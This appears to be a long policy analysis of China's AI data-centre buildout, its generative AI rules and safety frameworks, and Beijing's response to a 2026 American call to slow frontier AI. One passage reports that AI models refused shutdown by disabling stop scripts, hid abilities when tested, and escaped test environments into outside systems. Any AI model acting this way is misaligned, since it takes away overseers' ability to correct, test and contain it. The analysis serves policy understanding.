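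The CAICT figure has a different weakness, which is that its sample probably leaves out many of the chips that large companies run for themselves. The figure is based on 3.8 billion hours of available chip time in 2025, which about 434,000 chips can supply in a year, but Huawei alone had sold 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by March 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Large companies' own chips are also the busiest. Alibaba's chief executive has said that hardly any card in its cloud is idle, and the leading computing platforms report 90–95% use.

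China has both a shortage of computing power and idle capacity, as the Party-run magazine Banyuetan noted in the headline of *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026). Many local centres are too small, have weak or mismatched chips, or are too far from customers who need fast answers. Some inland hubs still consist mostly of ordinary servers that cannot run large models well. Investors had also expected to rent chips to companies training their own models, but TechSpot reports that this business became much less certain after DeepSeek's cheap models appeared in early 2025.

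### What Beijing has done about it

The best-known criticism came from Xi, who complained at a conference on cities in July 2025 that officials always propose the same projects: AI, computing power and electric cars. He then asked, in Fu's translation, "Should every province in the country really be developing in these directions?" According to The Strategist, Xi also warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave their posts before the debts come due.

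Other warnings soon followed. In August 2025, when the State Council published the AI+ initiative, officials said that localities should avoid disorderly competition and not all rush in at once. A commentary in People's Daily told local governments to build on their own strengths. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that duplicated AI projects would lead to overcapacity and bad debts.

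These are the standard complaints of the campaign against involution, which the Party leadership began in 2024. The campaign has mainly targeted industries such as solar panels and electric cars, where too many producers cut prices until nobody makes money. AI computing only partly fits this pattern. Local governments have duplicated each other's data centres as they did solar factories, but good AI chips are scarce and expensive. Officials can ask solar companies to produce less, but in AI they want fewer bad data centres and more good ones.

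Beijing also has firmer tools than speeches. It has repeated a rule that data centres should reach at least 60% use, and it bars new large ones in cities where existing centres are below 50%. The effect of these rules depends on who measures use and how. A city can pass with most of its chips idle if officials count the racks that hold servers rather than the hours that chips work, a measure that much of the country might fail.

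The five-year plan, too, calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer reads this as the central government reasserting its authority over where data centres go. The central government is also linking scattered data centres into a national network that can sell their spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which draws on a Reuters report. About 70% of China's AI computing was connected to the network by July 2026.

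Sheng and colleagues, three economists, propose going further, with a yellow warning for places where use falls below 40% and a red one below 30%. Places with a warning could not approve new projects and would get a smaller bond quota the following year. This would address the cause of the problem by penalising officials financially for building underused centres. The proposal is not government policy.

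### What was actually cancelled

There is little evidence that Beijing has stopped particular projects. The Strategist says several expansions have been halted but names none. The cancellations with names and figures come from companies, which give commercial reasons.

In September 2026, Nongshang Environment, a landscaping company that had moved into computing, dropped an 84-million-yuan project in Guangzhou. *因为“钱没到位”，300536叫停拟投8369万元智算基建项目* (黄, 2026) reported that the shareholders had not paid in their capital and the banks had changed their terms. Another company lost about 1.1 billion yuan of expected revenue when the terms for two China Mobile buildings in Yangzhou changed. A third had several computing contracts terminated, and none of the explanations for the three cases mentions an order to stop.

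Beijing may still have influenced the Guangzhou case, since the company blamed national credit policy among other things. Restricting credit works more slowly and less visibly than a ban. It also affects weak borrowers first, and Nongshang had lost money for three years in a row.

| Brake | Known effect by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Xi's question and officials' warnings, 2025 | Criticism only |
| Bar on new large centres where use is low | Some expansions reportedly halted, none named |
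| Tighter credit | At least one small project dropped |
| National computing network | Links centres, without merging or closing them |
| Warnings tied to bond quotas | Proposed by economists |

China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled between March 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes Xi's question and its aftermath. In the first seven months of 2026, both the number and the value of data-centre contracts worth over 100 million yuan rose by more than 18%, according to 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026). Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 still named AI as an industry to develop in their new five-year plans. By that measure, AI is less crowded than drones and light aircraft, which 257 cities chose.

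A shortage of money may restrain local governments more than instructions from Beijing do. Arcesati describes many of those joining the AI+ campaign as short of cash, and those with the weakest finances have the most to lose from an empty data centre.

Beijing does restrain AI investment, but only mildly, and its concerns are waste and debt. None of these criticisms or rules refers to the danger of the models that the data centres might train. Xi's question was about which provinces should build, and he did not suggest in it that the country as a whole should build less.

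### Does consolidation help frontier development?

Cancelling local data centres would more likely increase than reduce the compute available to others, including frontier developers, because chips are scarcer than buildings or money. 虎嗅 estimates that demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds 4.2 million a year, while SMIC could produce about 2.6 million. When a county drops its data centre, the chips it would have bought go to another customer. Schaefer similarly argues that small installations compete with the large cloud companies for the same limited supply and use it less efficiently.

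The government also wants larger clusters. By early 2026 China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips, according to Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *Qiushi*. The August plan calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 chips, and the largest would be big enough for frontier training.

Consolidation will help less with the chips already installed. A developer cannot combine a thousand idle chips in each of a hundred towns into one frontier cluster, because long distances and mixed hardware would make training too slow. The national network can give the idle chips simpler work, such as answering users' questions. If they can run current models, this would free better chips for training.

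A severe credit squeeze could change this, since the large technology companies are now spending more than they earn, but so far they show no sign of slowing. Beijing's effort will therefore probably lead to fewer empty buildings and more compute at a few large sites. The central government could also supervise those sites more easily if it ever wanted to limit what developers train there.

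## What do China's own safety rules restrain?

China regulates AI services more closely than most countries do, but its binding rules mostly take effect when a company offers a model to the public. They put almost no limit on how powerful a model a company may train.

The main text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a model used only inside the company that developed it falls outside the Measures, however capable it is.

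### Filing and security assessment

Filing is the main hurdle before launch. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Because this criterion is based on public influence rather than technical power, it covers a chatbot with a weak model and millions of users, but not a much stronger model that only runs a company's own factories.

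According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), a company has to file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the CAC, in Beijing, and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. If its product simply calls a model that another company has already filed, it only has to register with the local office.

For the security assessment, the company tests itself against a technical standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) covers training data, the model's answers and the operator's safeguards. A developer should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. It then puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model should also decline at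 least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

TC260 also added a supply-chain assessment of the hardware and software the model runs on. A company that files a chatbot therefore has to consider where its chips come from as well as what the chatbot tells people.

Filing does affect training, because Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to use lawful data and lawful foundation models and to respect copyright and privacy when they train. But these duties concern what goes into a model, not its size or abilities, and they apply only to companies that offer a service. Inspectors may ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service, though under the Measures the company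 could still keep training its next model.

### Does filing delay or change releases?

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had been filed, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings therefore rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The filing system has not stopped a rapid increase in the number of products, although these totals exclude rejected applications and do not show how long companies waited.

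An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that its model had failed its first review for reasons that were not clear. The company guessed at the problem, changed the model's answers and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months and delayed the release.

Foreign companies can wait longer to complete the filing. Apple completed it for Apple Intelligence features on tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). American users of those devices had received the first features two years earlier. The filing explains only part of the delay, since Apple also needed a Chinese partner. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC was holding up Apple's joint application with Alibaba because of the trade dispute with Washington, which would mean that officials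 were using a safety procedure for bargaining.

There is less evidence that filing delays new versions of frontier models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* finds that the public records list model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry, and that few developers filed again when they updated a model. This fits the CAC's figures for September and October 2026, which record 133 new services but only one change to an existing filing. Regulators may learn about updates in other ways, but a company whose model family is already on file can probably release a much stronger version without repeating the whole procedure. The best-documented delay to a Chinese frontier model, DeepSeek's in 2025, came from trouble with Huawei's chips.

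The rules are also weak on open-weight releases. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide services, including through a programming interface. They do not mention publishing a model's weights for others to download.

Chinese developers can still fairly argue that they face stricter release rules than American developers do. No general federal law requires an American company to file a chatbot with a regulator and pass a content assessment before launch. If both governments agreed to check models before release, American companies would have to change more, because China already has the offices, forms and testing standards.

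The argument is weaker for frontier risks, because China did not design its checks for them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. A model could give acceptable answers to every political question and still help an attacker break into a power grid.

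### Labels, ethics review and the Cybersecurity Law

Once a service is running, the provider has to label its output. The CAC and three other agencies issued detailed rules that took effect in September 2025. They require a label people can see or hear, such as a caption, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content have to check for these labels too. The rules govern the use of AI, and the CAC enforces them. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest, reports that in April 2026 the CAC penalised AI platforms for missing labels.

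Ethics review starts earlier, before a research project begins. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists the national measures on science and technology ethics review among the rules that influence China's AI industry. These measures, which the science ministry and nine other bodies put into effect in December 2023, require an organisation doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee. The committee must approve each project and can later suspend or end it. Outside experts must also review some projects, including the development of models that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for dangerous settings.

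This is the closest thing in the Chinese rules to approval before training, but it does little to restrain frontier development. The committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to train the model. Its members consider issues such as fairness, privacy and harm to participants, and the list of projects that need outside review does not mention general capability. TC260 published the more recent *Guidelines on the Ethics and Safety of AI Applications 1.0* in May 2026, and the law firm Han Kun lists them among that month's new rules. These guidelines concern applications.

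The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these measures. The legislature amended it in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting algorithm research, promoting training data and computing infrastructure, and improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives officials a legal basis for later safety rules but imposes no duties on developers itself, and its support for research, data and computing would help them train more.

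### The 2026 opinions on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued joint opinions on AI agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official called them a "concrete measure" for carrying out the State Council's AI+ opinions and cited the target of over 70% adoption by 2027. They are therefore a policy directive, like the AI+ opinions, and not a ministry-level rule like the 2023 Measures. They set out what officials should promote and what companies can expect, but a penalty would normally need a basis in another rule.

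The official named leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour as risks. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. Reuters writes that the opinions "require" these improvements from developers, which is probably too strong a word for a document of this kind.

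The opinions cover research and development as well as use. The CAC official said the opinions set red lines and build safety and controllability into the whole process. But the official also said that application drives the policy, with new uses leading to further innovation. An agent that stops when its user tells it to is safer and easier to sell, so these requirements could help China meet its adoption target.

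Agents were already sensitive for another reason. Just over two weeks earlier, the government had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The government acted quickly and firmly, but to control who would own the technology rather than to limit how capable it was.

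| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Measures (2023) | A public service; filing if it can influence opinion | CAC and other agencies | Release and use, plus training data |
| Labelling rules (2025) | AI-generated content for the public | CAC and three other agencies | Use |
| Ethics review (2023) | Research in sensitive areas | The organisation's committee, outside experts, ministries | Research, before it starts |
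| Cybersecurity Law, AI article (2026) | No trigger for developers | Duties fall on the state | Support and supervision of AI in general |
| Agent opinions (2026) | Development and use of agents | CAC, NDRC and MIIT guide the work | Mostly use, some design |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 issues under the CAC's guidance, has much more on the dangers that lead some researchers to favour a slowdown. The framework is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, says regulators may still use it as a benchmark when overseeing companies (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

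In the first version, from September 2024, TC260 divided risks into those inside AI systems and those that come from using them. It also said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, a scenario that reads like the work of Western safety researchers.

In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a third category for wider social effects. It also wrote more about how AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a danger already listed in the first version. Sheehan and Singer regard the passages on open-weight models as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, though they find the proposed remedies unsatisfying. To address loss of control, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control"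 for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the different stages of a system's life. One measure, for the development stage, is a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

Version 2.0 even touched on the building race among local governments. It listed the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" as a risk, according to China Daily (2025), but the passage cited data centres' use of electricity, land and water, not the models they might train.

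TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface says that AI is already showing signs of "self-acceleration", as models learn on their own and recursively improve themselves. It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control. People who want a slowdown start from the same observation, but the framework concludes only that the trend needs attention and vigilance.

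They also describe behaviour that developers have already reported. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Some broke out of their test environment to get a better score and entered real outside systems. Reuters reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

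These cases are hard to address under China's binding rules, which rely heavily on tests before release. A model that hides its abilities from testers could pass an assessment it should fail. A model can also escape while its developer is still testing it, before there is a service for the Measures to cover. Laws against hacking would still apply, but only after the damage was done.

### Innovation as the first priority

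TC260's general principle in version 3.0 makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence makes preventing and defusing risks the "starting point" and ultimate aim, and calls for research on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks. Under a later principle, AI must always stay under human control through laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response.

TC260 calls development the "first priority", a stock Party phrase it had already used in 2024, but it also wants timely action against any risk to human survival. The phrase does not by itself show that TC260 ranks growth above survival. Still, the drafters kept it while their account of the dangers grew much more serious, and anyone who opposes a limit on training can quote it. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice",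 although they thought the growing technical detail might make its concern for safety more than symbolic.

The methods in version 3.0 are mostly compatible with continued growth. TC260 wants regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new technology under supervision, with room to make and correct mistakes. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a CAC research institute described three layers of testing, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. Another official admitted that there is still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components or weak safeguards.

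TC260 also lists export controls as a safety risk. It accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to block development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It warns that this creates a serious risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services.

Under this definition, a Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia one makes Chinese AI safer, even if the developer uses it to train a more dangerous model. There is a reasonable case for including supply, since a hospital that depends on AI could suffer if its provider lost access to software updates. But the list of risks now includes both AI that may escape human control and foreign measures that slow Chinese AI. A slowdown that relied on American chip controls would reduce the first risk by making the second worse, and TC260's general principles do not establish which risk should take priority.

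### Thresholds, approval and the power to stop

To limit frontier development, a government first has to decide which models count as frontier models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ and requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks even from models they use only internally. China's Measures set no compute threshold and exempt internal use. American rules can therefore be looser than Chinese ones for an ordinary chatbot but stricter for an unreleased frontier model.

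The framework's grading scheme is the closest thing China has to a capability threshold. Version 2.0 has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Version 3.0 keeps these three factors. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risk. Such a standard could become a capability threshold if regulators gave enough weight to intelligence, but the other two factors depend on how people use a system, which nobody can fully know while it is still in training.

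No binding measure in the table requires a developer to get a government licence for a large training run, or explicitly allows a regulator to halt a run because the model is becoming too capable. Ethics committees provide a kind of approval before research starts and could stop a project, but they would usually have to act against their own employer. Regulators can suspend a public service, and the circuit breakers in version 2.0 are controls that developers build into their own systems. TC260's call for timely action against threats to human survival could help an official justify stopping a run, but its framework is voluntary and doesn't give the official the authority to do so.

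Voluntary texts can quickly become binding in China. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first framework, and some of the plan's labelling standards took effect within the next nine months, according to Sheehan and Singer. They expect Beijing to keep relying on standards and model tests because these are easier to revise than laws and burden companies less.

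### Will an AI law fill the gaps?

China had no comprehensive AI law at the start of December 2026, although work on one had sped up. The State Council called for faster progress in its 2026 legislative plan, and in March the justice minister promised quicker research. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would accelerate a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, Caixin reported. Three days later the legislature adopted new laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

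A law could supply what the current rules lack. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle, which could include training, as in the five-year plan. But Wang gave no date and did not mention a threshold, a licence or a power to stop training. The NDRC, which announced the law, also coordinates the AI+ initiative, so it has the job of spreading AI as fast as possible. It also plans separate legislation on data, compute and algorithms. A limit on large training runs would fit naturally into a law on compute, but Wang said that legislation was meant to safeguard these inputs.

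## How did China respond when a slowdown was proposed?

Almost a year before the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, some of China's best-known scientists backed a stricter measure. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

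The signatories said explicitly that nobody should build such a system until someone shows how to control it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative implies this only if read strictly.

Zeng's argument for going slowly appeared in January 2026 in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. The paper's editors do not print views that the leadership considers unacceptable, so a Chinese scientist could evidently argue for restraint in public. But Zeng is an adviser with no power to set policy, and the leadership did not adopt his position by letting him publish it.

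The small number of such articles is a poor guide to Chinese opinion. Yaqiu Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), an essay for the American website Lawfare, that the debate in China is quiet because the state controls it, not because people agree with the state's policy.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, published an essay on pacing frontier AI development. He wanted more time to deal with safety risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the idea, according to *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

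The essay followed two weeks of alarming disclosures, which Chen Qingrui (2026) lists in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. On 1 September OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 9 September Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four security tests. Amodei predicted a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

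Much of the essay concerned China, and Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against Chinese companies that "distil" American models by training their own models on the outputs. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

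The proposal combined a voluntary American slowdown with chip controls that would slow Chinese companies by leaving them short of chips. According to Chen Qingrui's account of a Reuters report, Amodei thought that democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. For example, American companies with a six-month lead would fall behind if they stopped training for longer than that while Chinese companies continued. If export controls delayed the Chinese companies by another six months, the Americans could stop for up to a year.

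Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The United States could reconcile the two aims by first widening its lead and then negotiating. But China would then enter the talks in a weaker position, having lost more of the foreign technology its diplomats have spent years trying to keep available.

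Someone in Beijing could therefore object to any of three things in the essay: slowing down at all, slowing down on terms that Americans set to protect their lead, or the chip controls. In a later negotiation, Washington could remove the objection to the chip controls by relaxing them, and the two governments might address the objection to American terms by agreeing to equal limits. Neither step would satisfy someone who thinks that frontier development should not slow down.

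The essay Chinese officials were responding to came from a company executive, not the US government. The government disagreed with him about slowing down, although it already enforced chip controls of the kind he wanted. Donald Trump said on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety.

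### Who said "fearmongering" and who said "Cold War"?

News reports often combined several Chinese statements and presented them as the view of "Beijing". The statements came from two ministries and a newspaper, and one predates the essay.

The term "fearmongering" comes from the foreign ministry's response at its press conference on 14 September. A reporter asked the ministry to comment, saying that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei considered a Chinese lead a risk to American national security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote open, inclusive and beneficial AI. He added that spreading threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interests. Wu and Cao (2026) reported his reply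 for Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*.

The phrase that Associated Press translates as "fearmongering" is *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi* (散播各种威胁叙事), literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". It more likely refers to claims that China is a threat than to warnings about AI itself, though the English translation could suggest the latter. In the state-run newspaper Legal Daily's report, *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), the question is only about American AI companies that call Chinese AI a threat to the United States, and the request for a slowdown does not appear.

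Guo's reply therefore neither rejected nor welcomed a slowdown, although headlines such as Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) suggest that Beijing rejected one. If Beijing wanted the United States to slow down, Guo had an easy opportunity to say so and did not take it.

In an editorial on 13 September, the Party-run tabloid Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI through technological barriers and keep China out of global governance. It also said that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development" (The Straits Times). Global Times editorials indicate what the Party tolerates or encourages, but they do not commit the government, and the newspaper is often harsher than the government's diplomats.

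Stan reports a third phrase, "technological hegemony", as the commerce ministry's answer to Amodei. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the ministry used these words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The question in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* shows that the ministry was answering a notice of 8 September, in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary of Global Times' later report on Amodei, also connects the ministry's criticism to distillation.

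The commerce ministry's statement still helps show what China would accept. A ministry spokesperson called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. But the ministry also said that Xi and Trump had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that China was willing to hold professional discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

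*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) says the foreign ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. The ministry did dismiss them as fearmongering, but the claim that they were designed to preserve American supremacy is closer to the Global Times editorial.

### The argument about motives

Global Times also asked Xiang and two other Chinese specialists about the essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap and capable Chinese open-source models were threatening Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his company. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that AI companies gain from making their products seem dangerous. Liu argued that if AI decides the fate of nations,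 an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and the barriers to competitors.

The newspaper quoted several critics in the United States who said much the same. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for stock market listings.

The commercial motive is plausible, but a company can profit from a true warning, so the motive is little evidence either way about whether frontier development is dangerous. Liu seems to have accepted this, since he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

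In the same newspaper that day, Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, made a different complaint. He told Chen Qingrui that American policymakers feared China would catch up if the United States slowed down or regulated more tightly, and he called this a narrow view that pushed safety and long-term risks aside. Global Times thus criticised Amodei for wanting to slow China and American politicians for refusing to slow the United States. Both criticisms target the idea that America must win a race, and neither requires opposing a slowdown. Xin also objected to American terms, saying that countries should not use AI governance to lock in an existing lead.

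Others in the article were less open to restraint. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The most senior Chinese official to write about AI's dangers that weekend listed six risks without mentioning a slowdown. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the internet regulator. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site (2026), found no sign that he had timed it to answer Amodei, and one day would have been very little time to write and clear a minister's article.

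The financial news service Gelonghui (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, published long extracts. Chen's risks were:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. Chen noted that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026.
- **Cyberattacks.** He named two American systems, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding and exploiting software flaws was becoming an industrial process.
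- **Espionage.** Foreign intelligence services can gather data more easily with AI, and Chinese users leak secrets by typing them into foreign products.
- **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use blacklists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back in the name of national security.
- **Social order.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions create problems that existing laws and ethical rules do not cover.
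- **War.** The side with better algorithms can see, judge and strike more precisely, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six headings is about an AI system escaping human control, the danger that most concerns Amodei and that Chinese regulators described the next day in the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Chen wrote mainly about how people and states might use AI against China, which is natural for the head of an intelligence service. Chen has the strongest professional interest in AI threats of any minister, but did not present the technology's speed as the main problem.

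His second risk could have been a reason for him to support a slowdown. If the newest American models make it easier to attack Chinese infrastructure, China would be safer if American companies took longer to build the next ones. But his fourth risk is a reason to oppose a slowdown, because he considers limits on the spread of technology dangerous in themselves. Internetua notes that this repeats Xi's July complaint about stretching the concept of national security.

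Chen proposed both controlling AI and building domestic capacity. He called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks so that the technology would develop in a healthy and orderly way, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Caixin (2026), in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, links this to the 15th Five-Year Plan's programme for modernising the national security system. Chen also told readers to recognise AI's opportunities and seize the initiative while guarding against its risks. David Cowhig, a translator of Chinese documents, similarly concludes in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) that China plans to advance on every AI front despite the ministry's concerns.

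Amodei and Chen had more in common than the angry replies suggested. Each thought the other's country endangered his own with its AI, and each wanted his own country to be ahead. But Amodei thought a large enough lead would allow the leading country to slow down, and Chen did not draw that conclusion.

### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

While newspapers and spokespeople argued, the US and Chinese governments were preparing to talk. The preparations built on an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails", reached during Trump's visit to China in May. Wang counts the agreement among the visit's few concrete results. In mid-September, officials planned a discussion of frontier AI safety ahead of a meeting between Xi and Trump on 24 September (The Straits Times).

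The leaders met in Washington and agreed to a dialogue whose subjects included superintelligence. They also agreed on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Superintelligence, the central term in the 2025 open letter, had not previously been a subject for the two leaders' officials.

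A dialogue does not limit anyone's training runs. An incident mechanism mostly applies after something has gone wrong, like the monitoring and emergency response in China's own rules. To use it, the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. For example, if a model broke out of a test environment but did no damage, one side might report it and the other might not.

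But the September agreement is evidence against the idea that Beijing considers American concern about advanced AI a pretext. Ten days after the foreign ministry complained about threat narratives, Xi was willing to have his officials discuss the most extreme form of the technology with the United States, which was restricting China's access to chips.

Neither China nor the United States joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no common limit on AI, The Next Web reported. So China's absence is better evidence of its preference for forums it helped to create, or for direct talks with Washington, than of its view on a slowdown.

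A few days later, in mid-November, the Party Central Committee's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an article with a much graver warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In such an explosion, the self-improvement that regulators had noted in Framework 3.0 would speed up until people could no longer follow or control it.

Qiushi's editors choose articles that explain or prepare the Party's line, so the warning has more political weight than a scientist's signature on a foreign letter. How much it counts as policy depends on the author's position. Chen Yixin had used the same journal to present development and security as two wings of one body. A reader could accept that an intelligence explosion is possible and still conclude that China needs faster safety research, stricter supervision or more advanced models of its own.

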